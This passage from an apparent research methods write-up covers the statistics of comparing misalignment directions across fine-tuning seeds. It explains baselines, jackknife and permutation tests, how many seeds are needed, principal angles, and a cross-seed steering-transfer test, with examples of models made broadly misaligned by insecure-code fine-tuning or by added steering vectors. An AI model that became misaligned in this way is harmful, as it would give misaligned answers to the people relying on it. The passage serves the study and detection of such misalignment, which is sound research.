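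In case 2, when the controls have the same proportion of common component, H and B are both 0.80. Then c is 0.80 and the remaining cosine is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the correct value.

A more direct method is to average the control runs and remove that direction from each harmful run. With few controls, this removes too little because the average still contains noise from the control runs. In case 2, one control run would leave a cosine of 0.58, three would leave 0.43 and ten 0.32. The controls should also come from several harmless datasets, since an average over seeds of one dataset would keep whatever the model learned from that dataset.

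### Why the runs' own mean will not do

It is tempting to skip the controls and subtract the average of the harmful runs themselves. This produces a number that is almost independent of the data. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the vectors after the subtraction. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ = 0

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. If the vectors have similar lengths, there are n squared lengths to balance against n(n − 1) dot products, and the average cosine must be about

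−1 / (n − 1)

After the mean is subtracted from each run's direction, the average cosine between runs is −0.5 with three runs, −0.25 with five and −0.11 with ten, whether the seeds agreed almost perfectly or hardly at all. Projecting out the direction of the mean instead has the same effect, because the remainders still add up to zero.

With three models of similar shift length, removing their own mean shift would have left an average cosine near −0.5, which is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's index of 0.90. The common mode he removed must therefore have been narrower than everything the three models shared.

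Subtracting the average over several harmful datasets would cause another problem, because it would remove the shared effect of harmful training, which is often the subject of the study. Separate control runs avoid both problems.

### A common starting point

Even a cosine higher than every harmless control may partly result from the runs' shared starting point. Fine-tunes in these studies start from the same base checkpoint, so their first gradients are similar, and sometimes they also share an initial adapter.

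A base checkpoint may have only a few easy ways to become broadly misaligned. Nadaf found the directions for reckless speakers in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, and his interventions suggest that fine-tuning uses them. If so, the seeds do converge, but largely because they share a checkpoint, and a model from another pretraining run might have a different structure. Adding more seeds from the same checkpoint cannot test this explanation. A partial test would be to give each run its own short harmless fine-tune first, so that the starting weights differ a little while the coordinates stay comparable.

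The first gradient could also account for some of the agreement. The gradient-flow result for LoRA showed that a shared first gradient is enough to make the expected weight cosine positive. In Nadaf's runs on insecure and educational code, the estimated effects of the first step on the preference for misaligned answers had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets across 75 test prompts. The first step also predicted the prompts on which this preference would change most by step 375, with a correlation of about 0.79 for insecure code and 0.78 for educational code.

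The direction of the update changes after that first step, however. The finished updates of the three published models had cosines of 0.003 to 0.004 with the gradient of the preference, compared with about 0.019 for the first step on insecure code. To find out how much of a cross-seed cosine comes from the early steps, one could save each model at, say, step 20 and compare only the changes after that point. If these later changes have a much lower cosine than the full updates, the early steps produced most of the agreement.

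The effect of a common initialisation is harder to judge, as *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) illustrates. Instead of fine-tuning a language model, Ahtesham and Zhong kept it frozen and learned 256 directions in its activations, called atoms, that respond to changes in a sentence's meaning but little to changes in its wording. For each of seven models, they repeated the learning with five seeds, always starting from the principal components of the training data. For each pair of runs, they then matched the atoms to maximise the average absolute cosine.

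The mean cosine between paired atoms was between 0.659 and 0.770, depending on the model. When random directions replaced one run, the same pairing gave 0.045 to 0.065. Pairing raises the chance level because it selects favourable matches. For Mistral, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the random baseline was 0.045, while the absolute cosine of a single random pair averages about 0.012. A baseline therefore has to go through the same selection as the data.

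Ahtesham and Zhong also compared the learned atoms with their starting directions and found mean cosines of only 0.287 to 0.340. If two runs shared only what remained of the start, their atoms would have a cosine of roughly 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.1. The observed cosines between runs are far higher, so the runs moved a long way from the start and in similar directions.

The shared starting point may still have determined where the runs ended up. If several sets of atoms fit the data equally well, runs that begin at the same point may all reach the nearest set, while runs from other points reach different ones. Ahtesham and Zhong state that their result does not establish that independent initialisations would lead to the same directions. In a separate experiment, they started from random directions instead of the principal components. For Llama, the resulting atoms distinguished meaning from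 wording about as well (a ratio of 1.86, against 1.88), but the similar ratios do not show that the atoms were the same.

LoRA studies that use one seed for all runs are open to the same objection, and researchers can help answer it with harmless controls that reuse the harmful runs' seeds. Suppose a researcher trains a harmful and a harmless adapter from each of two seeds. The harmful adapter from seed 1 can then be compared with both harmless adapters. If same-seed cosines are higher than different-seed cosines on average over many such pairs, the difference measures what a shared initial A and data order contribute. The two harmful adapters have different seeds, so the cosine between them doesn't include that contribution.

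## How many seeds an error bar needs

A researcher needs an error bar to show that a cross-seed cosine exceeds a baseline. The number of cosines is a misleading guide to how narrow that error bar can be, because the cosines are not independent. A set of n runs forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three seeds give 3 cosines, five give 10 and fifteen give 105. But those 105 cosines come from only fifteen training runs, and if one run produces an unusual direction, all 14 cosines that involve it are low.

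Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they correlate the brain activity of every two people who watched the same film. In *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI*, 37 people give 666 correlations, which are hard to analyze because they aren't independent. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* handles this with a model that has a separate random effect for each of the two people in a pair. If one person's brain activity resembles nobody else's, the model attributes all 66 of that person's low correlations to a single cause.

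### The mean cosine and the average direction

Let R be the length of the average of the n difference directions, each of which has length one. If we multiply out the squared length of their sum, n²R², we get n products of a direction with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products between different runs. The mean pairwise cosine is therefore

c̄ = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

The mean cosine over all pairs therefore depends only on the number of seeds and R, the length of the average vector. R² overstates agreement because it includes the dot product of each direction with itself. For example, three perpendicular directions have a mean cosine of 0 but an R² of 1/3.

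Neuroscientists apply the same correction to the phase-locking value, which is the length of an average of unit vectors that represent signal timing. *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice* notes that the uncorrected value tends to be too high when observations are few, and *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* gives the corrected square as an unbiased estimator. For seeds, unbiased means that c̄ equals the expected cross-seed cosine on average, whether a study uses two seeds or fifty. Extra seeds only reduce the likely error in a single study's c̄.

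### The variance of the mean cosine

An average of some function over all pairs in a sample is a U-statistic, a type of estimator that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. For the mean cosine, its variance is

Var(c̄) = [4(n − 2) · ζ₁ + 2 · ζ₂] / [n(n − 1)]

Here ζ₂ is the variance of the cosine between two randomly chosen runs. ζ₁ is the covariance between two cosines that share one run, such as cos(1, 2) and cos(1, 3). It is large when some runs are consistently closer to the others than the rest are. The factor n − 2 appears because each cosine shares a run with 2(n − 2) other cosines. With ten seeds, that is 16 of the other 44.

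If ζ₁ were zero, the variance would be ζ₂ divided by the number of pairs, as for independent pairs. ζ₁ is zero in the shared-direction model used earlier because that model puts every run equally close to the shared direction, but real runs may differ in how close they are. The largest possible value of ζ₁ is ζ₂/2, which makes the variance 2ζ₂/n. The mean of the 45 cosines from ten seeds then has the same variance as the mean of five independent ones. For any ζ₁ above zero, the variance with many seeds is close to 4ζ₁/n, so it is inversely proportional to the number of runs, not the number of pairs.

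### Three seeds

If three seeds give pairwise cosines of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77, the mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.07/√3, or 0.040.

The jackknife uses runs as its unit instead. One leaves out each seed in turn, recomputes the mean cosine from the remaining seeds, and combines the results:

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n · Σ (c̄₍₋ᵢ₎ − c̄)² ]

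where c̄₍₋ᵢ₎ is the mean cosine without seed i. (For simplicity, c̄ stands for the average of the leave-one-out values too, because the two are equal here.) With three seeds, leaving one out leaves a single cosine, so the three values are again 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77. The standard error is √(2/3 × 0.0098), or 0.081.

With three seeds, the jackknife standard error is always exactly twice the naive one. We derived from the variance formula that the naive variance is correct on average if ζ₁ is zero, and the jackknife variance is correct on average if ζ₁ has its largest possible value. Three cosines can't show which case applies, so the larger standard error is the safer choice.

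Multiplying 0.081 by 4.30, the t value for 2 degrees of freedom, gives a rough 95% interval of 0.84 ± 0.35, or 0.49 to 1.19. The upper limit is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Researchers often avoid this problem with Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the scale near 1. Calculating the interval on that scale and converting it back gives about −0.01 to 0.99. Three high cosines are therefore compatible with almost any positive mean, unless the researcher has other evidence about how much runs vary.

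Two seeds give one cosine and no interval, because leaving out either seed leaves no pair to compare. A researcher can still estimate the extraction noise in that cosine by resampling prompts, but this doesn't show what a third run would give.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) provide an example with five seeds in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which lists all ten pairwise cosines. They trained a small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a limited set of directions, on sentences from a reasoning model with each seed. They then matched the 15 directions one-to-one between each pair of runs and averaged the cosines. The matching raises these values, and the vectors are not difference directions from fine-tuning, but the same statistics apply.

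| | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.850 | 0.834 | 0.894 | 0.837 |
| Seed 2 | | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.892 |
| Seed 3 | | | 0.909 | 0.972 |
| Seed 4 | | | | 0.911 |

The mean of the ten pairwise cosines is 0.886. Its standard error is 0.013 if the pairs are treated as independent, but 0.025 if it is estimated by leaving out one seed at a time. The three lowest cosines all involve seed 1, and without that seed the mean rises to 0.907. Using the larger standard error and 4 degrees of freedom, the interval is 0.886 ± 0.07. This is one-fifth as wide as the interval in the three-seed example, both because there are more seeds and because these runs varied less.

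### Why the bootstrap fails with few seeds

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval without a formula. It involves drawing n runs from the sample with replacement, recomputing the statistic, repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results. A resample usually contains some run more than once, and a run has a cosine of 1 with itself, which raises the mean. Any two picks in a resample have a 1/n chance of being the same run, or one in three with three seeds. In our example, the average bootstrap mean would be 0.893, well above the observed 0.84. This average equals R², which includes the same self-products.

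Resampling people can pair someone with themselves, but this matters less with many participants. *Reduced synchronized brain activity in schizophrenia during viewing of comedy movies* resamples 29 people rather than their 406 pairs, and only about 3% of the pairs in a typical resample match someone with themselves.

Dropping the duplicate pairs does not fix the bootstrap with three seeds. Ignoring order, there are only 10 distinct resamples. Three of them contain a single run repeated three times and have no usable pair. Six contain two different runs and give one of the original cosines, and the last contains all three runs and gives 0.84. The bootstrap can therefore produce only these few values, however many resamples we draw, and its 95% interval is just the range of the original cosines, 0.77 to 0.91.

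The number of distinct resamples grows to 126 with five runs and 92,378 with ten. Pulici and colleagues caution that their intervals from five collections of adapters rest on few distinct resamples and will be too narrow, so they rely on results pooled over more collections. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) reports simulations about brain recordings in which bootstrap tests that resampled people gave too many false positives when there were fewer than 20. For samples that small, the paper recommends a t-test across people. For cosines, the closest equivalent is the jackknife with a t interval.

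### Testing whether two conditions differ

Researchers often want to show that fine-tuning on two datasets, such as medical advice and insecure code, leads to different directions. A natural statistic is the mean cosine similarity between runs on the same dataset minus the mean between runs on different datasets. A permutation test recomputes this difference for every possible assignment of the dataset labels to the runs. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

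Three runs per condition allow 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the names of the two conditions leaves this statistic unchanged, so every value occurs at least twice and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A study with three seeds per condition therefore could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the two sets of directions were perfectly separate. The smallest possible p-value is 0.029 with four runs per condition and 0.008 with five. Two medical and two insecure-code runs would give a first answer on Olmo, but the smallest possible p-value would be 0.33.

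Seven runs split three and four can reach the same smallest p-value as eight runs split evenly. There are 35 ways to assign the seven runs, and none has a mirror image because swapping the condition names would change the group sizes. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/35, or 0.029.

A permutation test must shuffle the condition labels among runs, not among pairs of runs. Six runs, three per condition, give 6 cosines within conditions and 9 between them. Shuffling these 15 values freely gives 5,005 arrangements, most of which could not come from any assignment of labels to the six runs. The minimum p-value then appears to be 0.0002, about 500 times smaller than the real limit of 0.1.

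Pulici and colleagues permuted labels correctly on a much larger scale. For each of the 11,175 pairs among their 150 Wikipedia adapters, they measured how much the output directions of the two weight updates overlapped and how similar the two articles were in meaning. The correlation between these measures was 0.122. They randomly reassigned the articles to the adapters 10,000 times. Giving an adapter a different article changes all 149 of its pairs together, which preserves the dependence between pairs. The observed correlation was 4.4 standard deviations above the average correlation under reassignment (p < 0.001).

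If the 11,175 pairs had been independent, a correlation of 0.122 would have been about 13 standard deviations from zero. By our calculation, the pairs provided only as much information in this test as about 1,300 independent pairs. The result remained significant after correcting for this because there were 150 adapters, but a similar correction could easily overturn a result from a handful of seeds.

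Testing many layers, a common design choice, raises the number of runs a study needs. With 48 layers, the simple Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowers the threshold to about 0.001. Reaching it takes seven runs per condition, because the smallest p-value possible with six is 0.002. A researcher who chooses one layer in advance does not need this correction.

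Using the same seeds in both conditions helps separate the effect of the data from that of the initial matrix A. Runs with the same seed then form pairs, and the test should swap labels only within these pairs. With three seeds there are 8 possible assignments, so the minimum two-sided p-value is 0.25. With five seeds the minimum is 0.06, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds per condition.

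### Prompts are a second source of error

Researchers with one training run and many prompts sometimes compute an interval by resampling the prompts. Nadaf points out that this interval describes how the result would vary with different prompts, but not with a different training run. For one part of his analysis, he therefore added a term for the variance between seeds. Where a training condition had only one run, he used a value pooled from the conditions with several runs. The pooled standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.33, depending on which answers he scored.

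Pooling also makes sense for cosines, since ten datasets with two seeds each would give ten separate cosines. It assumes that retraining causes about the same variation in every condition, which is doubtful if some datasets make the model broadly misaligned on every run and others only on some runs.

The opposite mistake is to train many seeds, measure them all on one small set of prompts and resample only the seeds. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulates an equivalent case, with people in place of seeds and images or other stimuli in place of prompts. Two models of the brain performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, but each simulated experiment used only a small sample. Tests that accounted for variation between people but not between stimuli often found one model better. The false-positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people, because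 adding people made the tests more likely to detect differences that came from the particular stimuli.

Cosines have the same weakness when every model reads the same answer pairs, because extra seeds do not remove the errors that the models share. One solution is the cross-half estimate described earlier, with new random splits of the prompts. The 2021 paper instead resamples both factors and combines three variance estimates:

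σ² ≈ 2(σ²_people + σ²_stimuli) − σ²_both

The first two terms come from resampling people alone and stimuli alone, and the last from resampling both at once. The subtraction is necessary because each bootstrap also picks up measurement noise, and resampling both together counts this noise too often. Anyone adapting the formula to a few seeds would first have to deal with duplicated runs, for the reasons given above.

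### Solutions that no run reached

An interval for the mean cosine reflects the differences among the runs in the sample. If three seeds all give cosines of 0.95, the jackknife standard error is zero, yet a fourth seed might still produce a completely different direction.

Assume that a share p of all possible runs reaches some other solution. The probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p when all n runs agree:

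p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When three seeds agree, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would disagree with them is 63%, so their agreement does not show that most runs would reach the same result. If training reached either of two solutions with equal probability, three seeds would all match a quarter of the time.

The table combines this bound with the precision of the mean cosine. To calculate the intervals, we assumed that the runs vary as much as in the example with cosines of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77, and that the standard error is proportional to 1/√n.

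| Seeds | Pairs | 95% interval for the mean cosine | Upper bound on the share of runs that reach another solution, if all agree | Chance of missing a solution that 10% of runs reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 78% | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | ±0.35 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | ±0.17 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 45 | ±0.10 | 26% | 35% |
| 15 | 105 | ±0.08 | 18% | 21% |
| 29 | 406 | ±0.05 | 10% | 5% |

If 10% of runs reach a particular solution, it takes 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even the brain-encoding study, whose 15 seeds all did about equally well, can't rule out at 95% confidence an alternative solution that occurs in up to 18% of runs.

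A rare solution can also shift the mean cosine. Suppose that 90% of runs reach one solution and 10% reach another, and that the cosine is 0.95 between runs with the same solution and 0.30 between runs with different solutions. The expected cosine over all pairs is 0.83. But with three seeds, there is a 73% chance that every run reaches the common solution, which would give a mean of about 0.95.

Researchers applying the bound must decide what counts as the same solution before they look at the results. A cosine threshold is one option, but it should allow for extraction noise. Checking whether each model became broadly misaligned is also useful. The bound assumes that the seeds are a random sample of possible runs. If researchers discard runs that failed to train or did not become misaligned, the bound applies only to the kind of run that remains.

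### What published studies do

Many papers do not vary the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* cites Steven Bethard's 2022 review of 85 language processing papers. More than half used seeds in a potentially risky way, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

The paper runs RoBERTa-large, an earlier language model, with five seeds and reports the average share of identical answers over the ten pairs of runs, but gives no interval. It acknowledges that five seeds may be too few for broad conclusions. Its standard deviation of accuracy between seeds is also about 11% smaller than the usual estimate, because it divides by five instead of four.

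The averages in one of their results may conceal two failed runs. On one version of RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a reported spread of 18.2 percentage points, and agreement between runs averaged 72%. If the spread is the standard deviation that the paper's formula describes, the accuracy figures would fit three successful runs near 84% and two failed ones near 47%. This reading is plausible because accuracy on the other version of RTE in the study averaged 84%. The separate agreement values for the ten pairs of runs would show whether it is right. *A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI* acknowledges that averaging all pairs has the same limitation in its field, since the average contains no information about variability among people.

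Three seeds are still common. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) studies models trained on variants of the board game Othello and reports standard deviations over three training seeds. A standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate.

The meaning of an error bar also depends on what changes between seeds. Four of the standard deviations reported in the Othello study exceeded 0.1, and in three of those the spread came mostly from choosing a different setting for the editing method on each seed, not from the models. Choosing the best layer separately for each run could add the same kind of variation to a cross-seed cosine. When the Othello researchers refitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations,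 with six to ten seeds, its score changed by at most 0.0007. Repeating only the extraction in this way can give a tiny error bar that excludes any variation from training.

Keeping only the best of several seeds gives no error bar either. For a later part of their study, Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of steering vectors per model and used the set that did best on held-out data. This is a reasonable way to get good vectors, but the chosen set's results don't show how much the three sets differed.

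### Recommended numbers of seeds

The right number depends on the claim. The counts below follow from the calculations above and should be taken as minimums.

| Purpose | Runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| See roughly whether seeds agree | 3 | Enough to reveal gross disagreement, too few for a useful interval |
| Estimate the mean cross-seed cosine to within about 0.1 | 10 | Five may be enough if the runs vary as little as those of Venhoff and colleagues |
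| Show that two datasets give different directions at one layer chosen in advance | 5 per dataset | Smallest possible p-value of 0.008 |
| Show the same with seeds paired across datasets | 6 per dataset | Smallest possible p-value of 0.03 |
| Test 48 layers with a Bonferroni correction | 7 per dataset | Smallest possible p-value of 0.0006 |
| Rule out another solution in more than 10% of runs | 29 | 95% upper bound, if all runs agree |
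| Rule out another solution in more than 5% of runs | 59 | Same bound |

The run counts in the table are minimums, because they assume a study gets the smallest possible p-value. If the directions from two datasets overlap, the study will need more runs to detect the difference.

For small adapters, even 29 runs may not take much compute. Pulici and colleagues trained well over 150 rank-8 adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model and estimate that all their experiments together took a few hundred GPU hours. Fully fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model 29 times would take far more. A group that can manage only three such runs can still publish a useful result, as long as it does not claim that the direction they share is the only solution.

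The harmless controls also need several runs, because a comparison with a baseline includes the baseline's error. Pulici and colleagues averaged five control adapters for each collection of articles. Individual control adapters scored from 0.57 to 1.19 times as high as the adapters trained on the right article. With only one control run, they could have concluded either that the control was far worse or that it was better.

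Papers should report every pairwise cosine, as Venhoff and colleagues did, so that readers can compute the jackknife error and look for clusters. With 29 seeds, a heat map or a data file is enough. It also helps to report each run's cosine with the average of the other runs. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* describes both approaches for brain data and notes that these leave-one-out values are higher than pairwise ones, as the shared-direction model also predicts. Papers should therefore put the two kinds of value in separate columns and not use either as a baseline for the other.

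The paper should also state whether the seed changed the initial A, the data order, dropout, the sampling of answers or several of these. It should report whether all models received the same prompts, how each model behaved, whether the researchers discarded any runs, and whether they resampled runs, prompts or both.

### More seeds do not replace more base models

All the fine-tuning runs in a typical study start from one base model, so even a perfect estimate of their mean cosine applies only to that model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. It splits the variance of a result between the original training seed and the unlearning seed.

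For cross-seed cosines, suppose that a study estimates the mean cosine separately in each of m base models. Let τ² be the variance of the true mean cosine between base models and s² the squared standard error of each model's estimate. The variance of the overall average is then

(τ² + s²) / m

More seeds reduce s² but leave τ² unchanged, so with one base model, the standard error for a claim about base models in general never falls below τ. If τ is 0.05 and three seeds on one model give an s of 0.05, then 15 seeds on that model would give a total standard error of about 0.055. Spreading the same 15 runs over five base models would reduce it to 0.032. It would also let a researcher estimate τ from the data, which is impossible with one base model.

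*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses both kinds of collection. One contains 100 fine-tunes of a single pretrained BERT model, and the other contains ten fine-tunes, each with a different seed, of each of ten separately pretrained BERT models. Raw cosines between fine-tunes of different pretrained models would not be meaningful, but a researcher could compute the mean cross-seed cosine for each pretrained model and compare the ten means. This would show whether agreement between seeds is typical of such models or peculiar to one of them.

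## Whether similar directions mean the same solution

Even if a study has enough seeds to show that its cross-seed cosine is reliably high, the runs may have learned different things, because a model's behaviour can depend on a small part of its difference direction. Conversely, two runs with nearly perpendicular directions may misbehave in the same way and for the same reason.

### Similar vectors with different behaviour

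We can write any two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 as

v₁ = √0.975 · m + √0.025 · d

v₂ = √0.975 · m − √0.025 · d

where m and d are perpendicular unit vectors. Everything the two have in common lies along m. If only d affects misalignment, one vector makes the model more misaligned and the other makes it less so, despite the cosine of 0.95.

Two fine-tuning runs may shift a model's activations in similar directions and still produce different behavior. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. Low-rank LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They then compared each model's activation shift with a misalignment direction. The cosine was +0.17 for a rank-one LoRA run and −0.10 for full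 fine-tuning, so the two methods moved the model in opposite directions along this axis. But only 3% and 1% of the squared length of the shifts lay along it, so by our calculation the cosine between the two shifts could have been as high as 0.96.

Vectors built from different data can also be similar and still have little effect on a model's behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. They built steering vectors to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning. For Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors built from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, while random vectors would typically be within 0.02 of zero. Yet steering with them had almost no effect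 on two of the three question sets, and on the third it made the model mention the hint only about 5 percentage points more often.

Gemma-3 4B is a more extreme case. The researchers used template answers to build vectors for four different hints, and these vectors had a mean cosine of 0.88 at a middle layer. The mean was also 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B, but steering worked reliably only in the 12B model. The researchers didn't steer at the layer where they measured these cosines, so the 4B vectors might have had some effect there. The template answers also resembled one another, which could account for much of the similarity.

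### Different vectors with the same behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues also compared four ways of building a vector for the same hint. Two subtract mean activations, like the methods used to find a misalignment direction, and two use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes a chosen answer likely. In all three models, the absolute cosine between the optimised and mean-difference vectors was at most 0.04. The vectors' effects were still comparable. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

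These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the cosines come from a different question set, GPQA. On GPQA, the mean-difference vector raised the rate by only 6 points (90% interval ±9), so the effects may have been comparable mainly because they were all small. Cosines between the MMLU vectors would resolve this.

In a second example, from Gemma-3 12B, a vector built from the BBH question set also worked on MMLU, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. This example has a different weakness, which is that the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. The layers in between may have turned the BBH vector into something like the MMLU vector. A fairer comparison would add each vector at its own layer and measure the cosine between the resulting activation changes at the same later layer.

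Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect because, for small changes, a vector's effect on behaviour is proportional to its dot product with g, the direction in which the behaviour changes fastest. If two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of a with g, their effects are equal, but their cosine with each other can be as low as 2a² − 1. With a = 0.7, they can be perpendicular. This can happen in training. Nadaf reports that Runjin Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a trait's direction during fine-tuning failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

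Low cosine similarity between fine-tuning directions from different seeds is weak evidence that the runs found different solutions. For example, two LoRA runs had very different weight updates but no loss barrier between them.

### Runs that share a subspace

Fine-tuning directions from different seeds sometimes differ but lie in the same subspace, such as a plane. For example, a base model might have two perpendicular directions, p and q, where moving it along either one makes it misaligned. One seed might move the model along p, another along q, and a third along a mixture of the two. The cosine similarity between the first two seeds' directions is zero, although all three lie in the same plane.

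Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this in sparse autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the initialisation, and counted a direction as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. About half of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and nearly a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Yet a subspace fitted to the unstable directions of one run also fitted those of other runs well.

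An artificial dataset with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty of the directions were spread out, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces the runs learned for them were more similar than expected by chance. The data determined the plane fairly well but not the axes within it, so each seed produced different axes.

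The subspace was much less compact in GPT-2, where the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of their squared length on average, so chance could produce much of the agreement. The study examined autoencoders, not fine-tuned models, so it shows a possible mechanism but not that fine-tuning runs with different seeds behave this way.

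To look for a shared subspace, a researcher needs several directions from each run. One way to get them is to keep the difference mᵢ − aᵢ between misaligned and aligned answers for each prompt instead of averaging the differences. Singular value decomposition then finds the k perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences' total squared length as possible. The main output directions of a LoRA weight update can serve the same purpose.

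Principal angles compare two such subspaces. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θ_k. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂. Nadaf summarises them as an average squared cosine,

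overlap = (1/k) · Σ cos² θᵢ

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones of width d. If two runs span the same plane but their leading directions are 60 degrees apart, the single cosine is 0.5 and the overlap is 1.

Different patterns of angles can give the same average. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes that are 45 degrees apart in both directions. Nadaf's overlap of 0.182 between recklessness and writing style was an average over eight dimensions, so the squared cosines added up to about 1.5. Only the first one or two were sizeable, so the two subspaces largely shared one or two directions.

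Principal angles should replace the single cosine when each run has several directions of similar strength, because the order and exact axes of those directions are partly due to chance. When one direction dominates, the others are mostly noise and the single cosine is better. The researcher should fix the number of directions compared, k, in advance, since a larger k raises the overlap expected by chance and makes a small first angle more likely. For example, two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space typically contain a pair of directions with a cosine of about 0.15.

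Principal angles also ignore sign. A direction and its opposite span the same line, so the principal angle between them is zero, even though one may raise misalignment and the other lower it. Drake and Eberstadt's two fine-tuning methods differed in this way.

### The cross-seed transfer test

An intervention can test whether models fine-tuned with different seeds use the same mechanism. A researcher fine-tunes one base model on the same harmful data with two seeds, producing models A and B, and extracts a misalignment direction from each, v_A and v_B. The researcher then adds v_A to the base model's activations as it answers questions, and separately removes v_A from model B's activations. Repeating both interventions with v_B shows how large an effect to expect.

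The size of the addition needs a common scale. Nadaf added

h ← h + α · s · v

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a dose α of 0.3 shifts the activation by 30% of its usual length. His direction came from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, not from another seed, but his results show what a successful addition looks like. As the dose rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the share of misaligned answers went from 0.0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced none at any of these doses.

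At a dose of 0.5, the measured misalignment rate fell to about 5%. Hardly any answers were still coherent, but 87% of those that were coherent were misaligned. Researchers should therefore report coherence at every dose and give the misalignment rate both among all answers and among coherent ones.

Each half of the test needs its own controls. The control for adding a direction is to add random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and strengths. Drake and Eberstadt added a misalignment direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, and 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned. Random directions gave about 1.1%, so more than a third of the apparent effect was not specific to the direction. These two models were trained differently, and no published study appears to report such a transfer between seeds.

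The control for the removal is to remove a random subspace of the same rank, repeated over several draws because one draw may be unusual. Matching the rank is not enough, because a random direction carries about 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, while a direction that the model uses heavily carries far more, and removing it could disrupt the answers whatever it represents. A second control should therefore carry a similar share of the squared length, for example a direction for formal versus casual writing. A direction from a harmless fine-tune would test whether the common component is responsible.

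The cosine c between v_A and v_B predicts how much should transfer. Suppose model B's misalignment depends only on the component of its activations along v_B. Then removing v_A should remove roughly c² of that component, and adding v_A should act like adding c times as much v_B. (These predictions are our own.) With c = 0.8, removing v_A would remove about 64% of the component, and a dose of 0.30 of v_A would act like a dose of 0.24 of v_B. On Nadaf's curve, that would produce a misalignment rate under 20%, compared with 45% for a dose of 0.30 of v_B. Because misalignment rises steeply with dose, comparing the doses that produce equal rates is better than comparing the rates at one dose.

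If transfer were well above these predictions, the seeds would have more in common than the cosine suggests. Transfer well below them would mean that the similar parts of the vectors do not cause the misalignment.

The table gives the main outcomes when both directions pass the test in their own models, with effects well beyond those of the controls and little loss of coherence. If a direction fails the test in its own model, its failure to transfer to the other model is uninformative.

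| Adding v_A to the base model | Removing v_A from model B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| As much misalignment as adding v_B | As large a reduction as removing v_B | Supports a shared mechanism |
| As much misalignment as adding v_B | Little or no reduction | The base model can become misaligned through v_A, but B does not depend on it |
| Little or no misalignment | As large a reduction as removing v_B | Both seeds need the direction, but it is not sufficient |
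| Little or no misalignment | Little or no reduction | Evidence against a shared mechanism |

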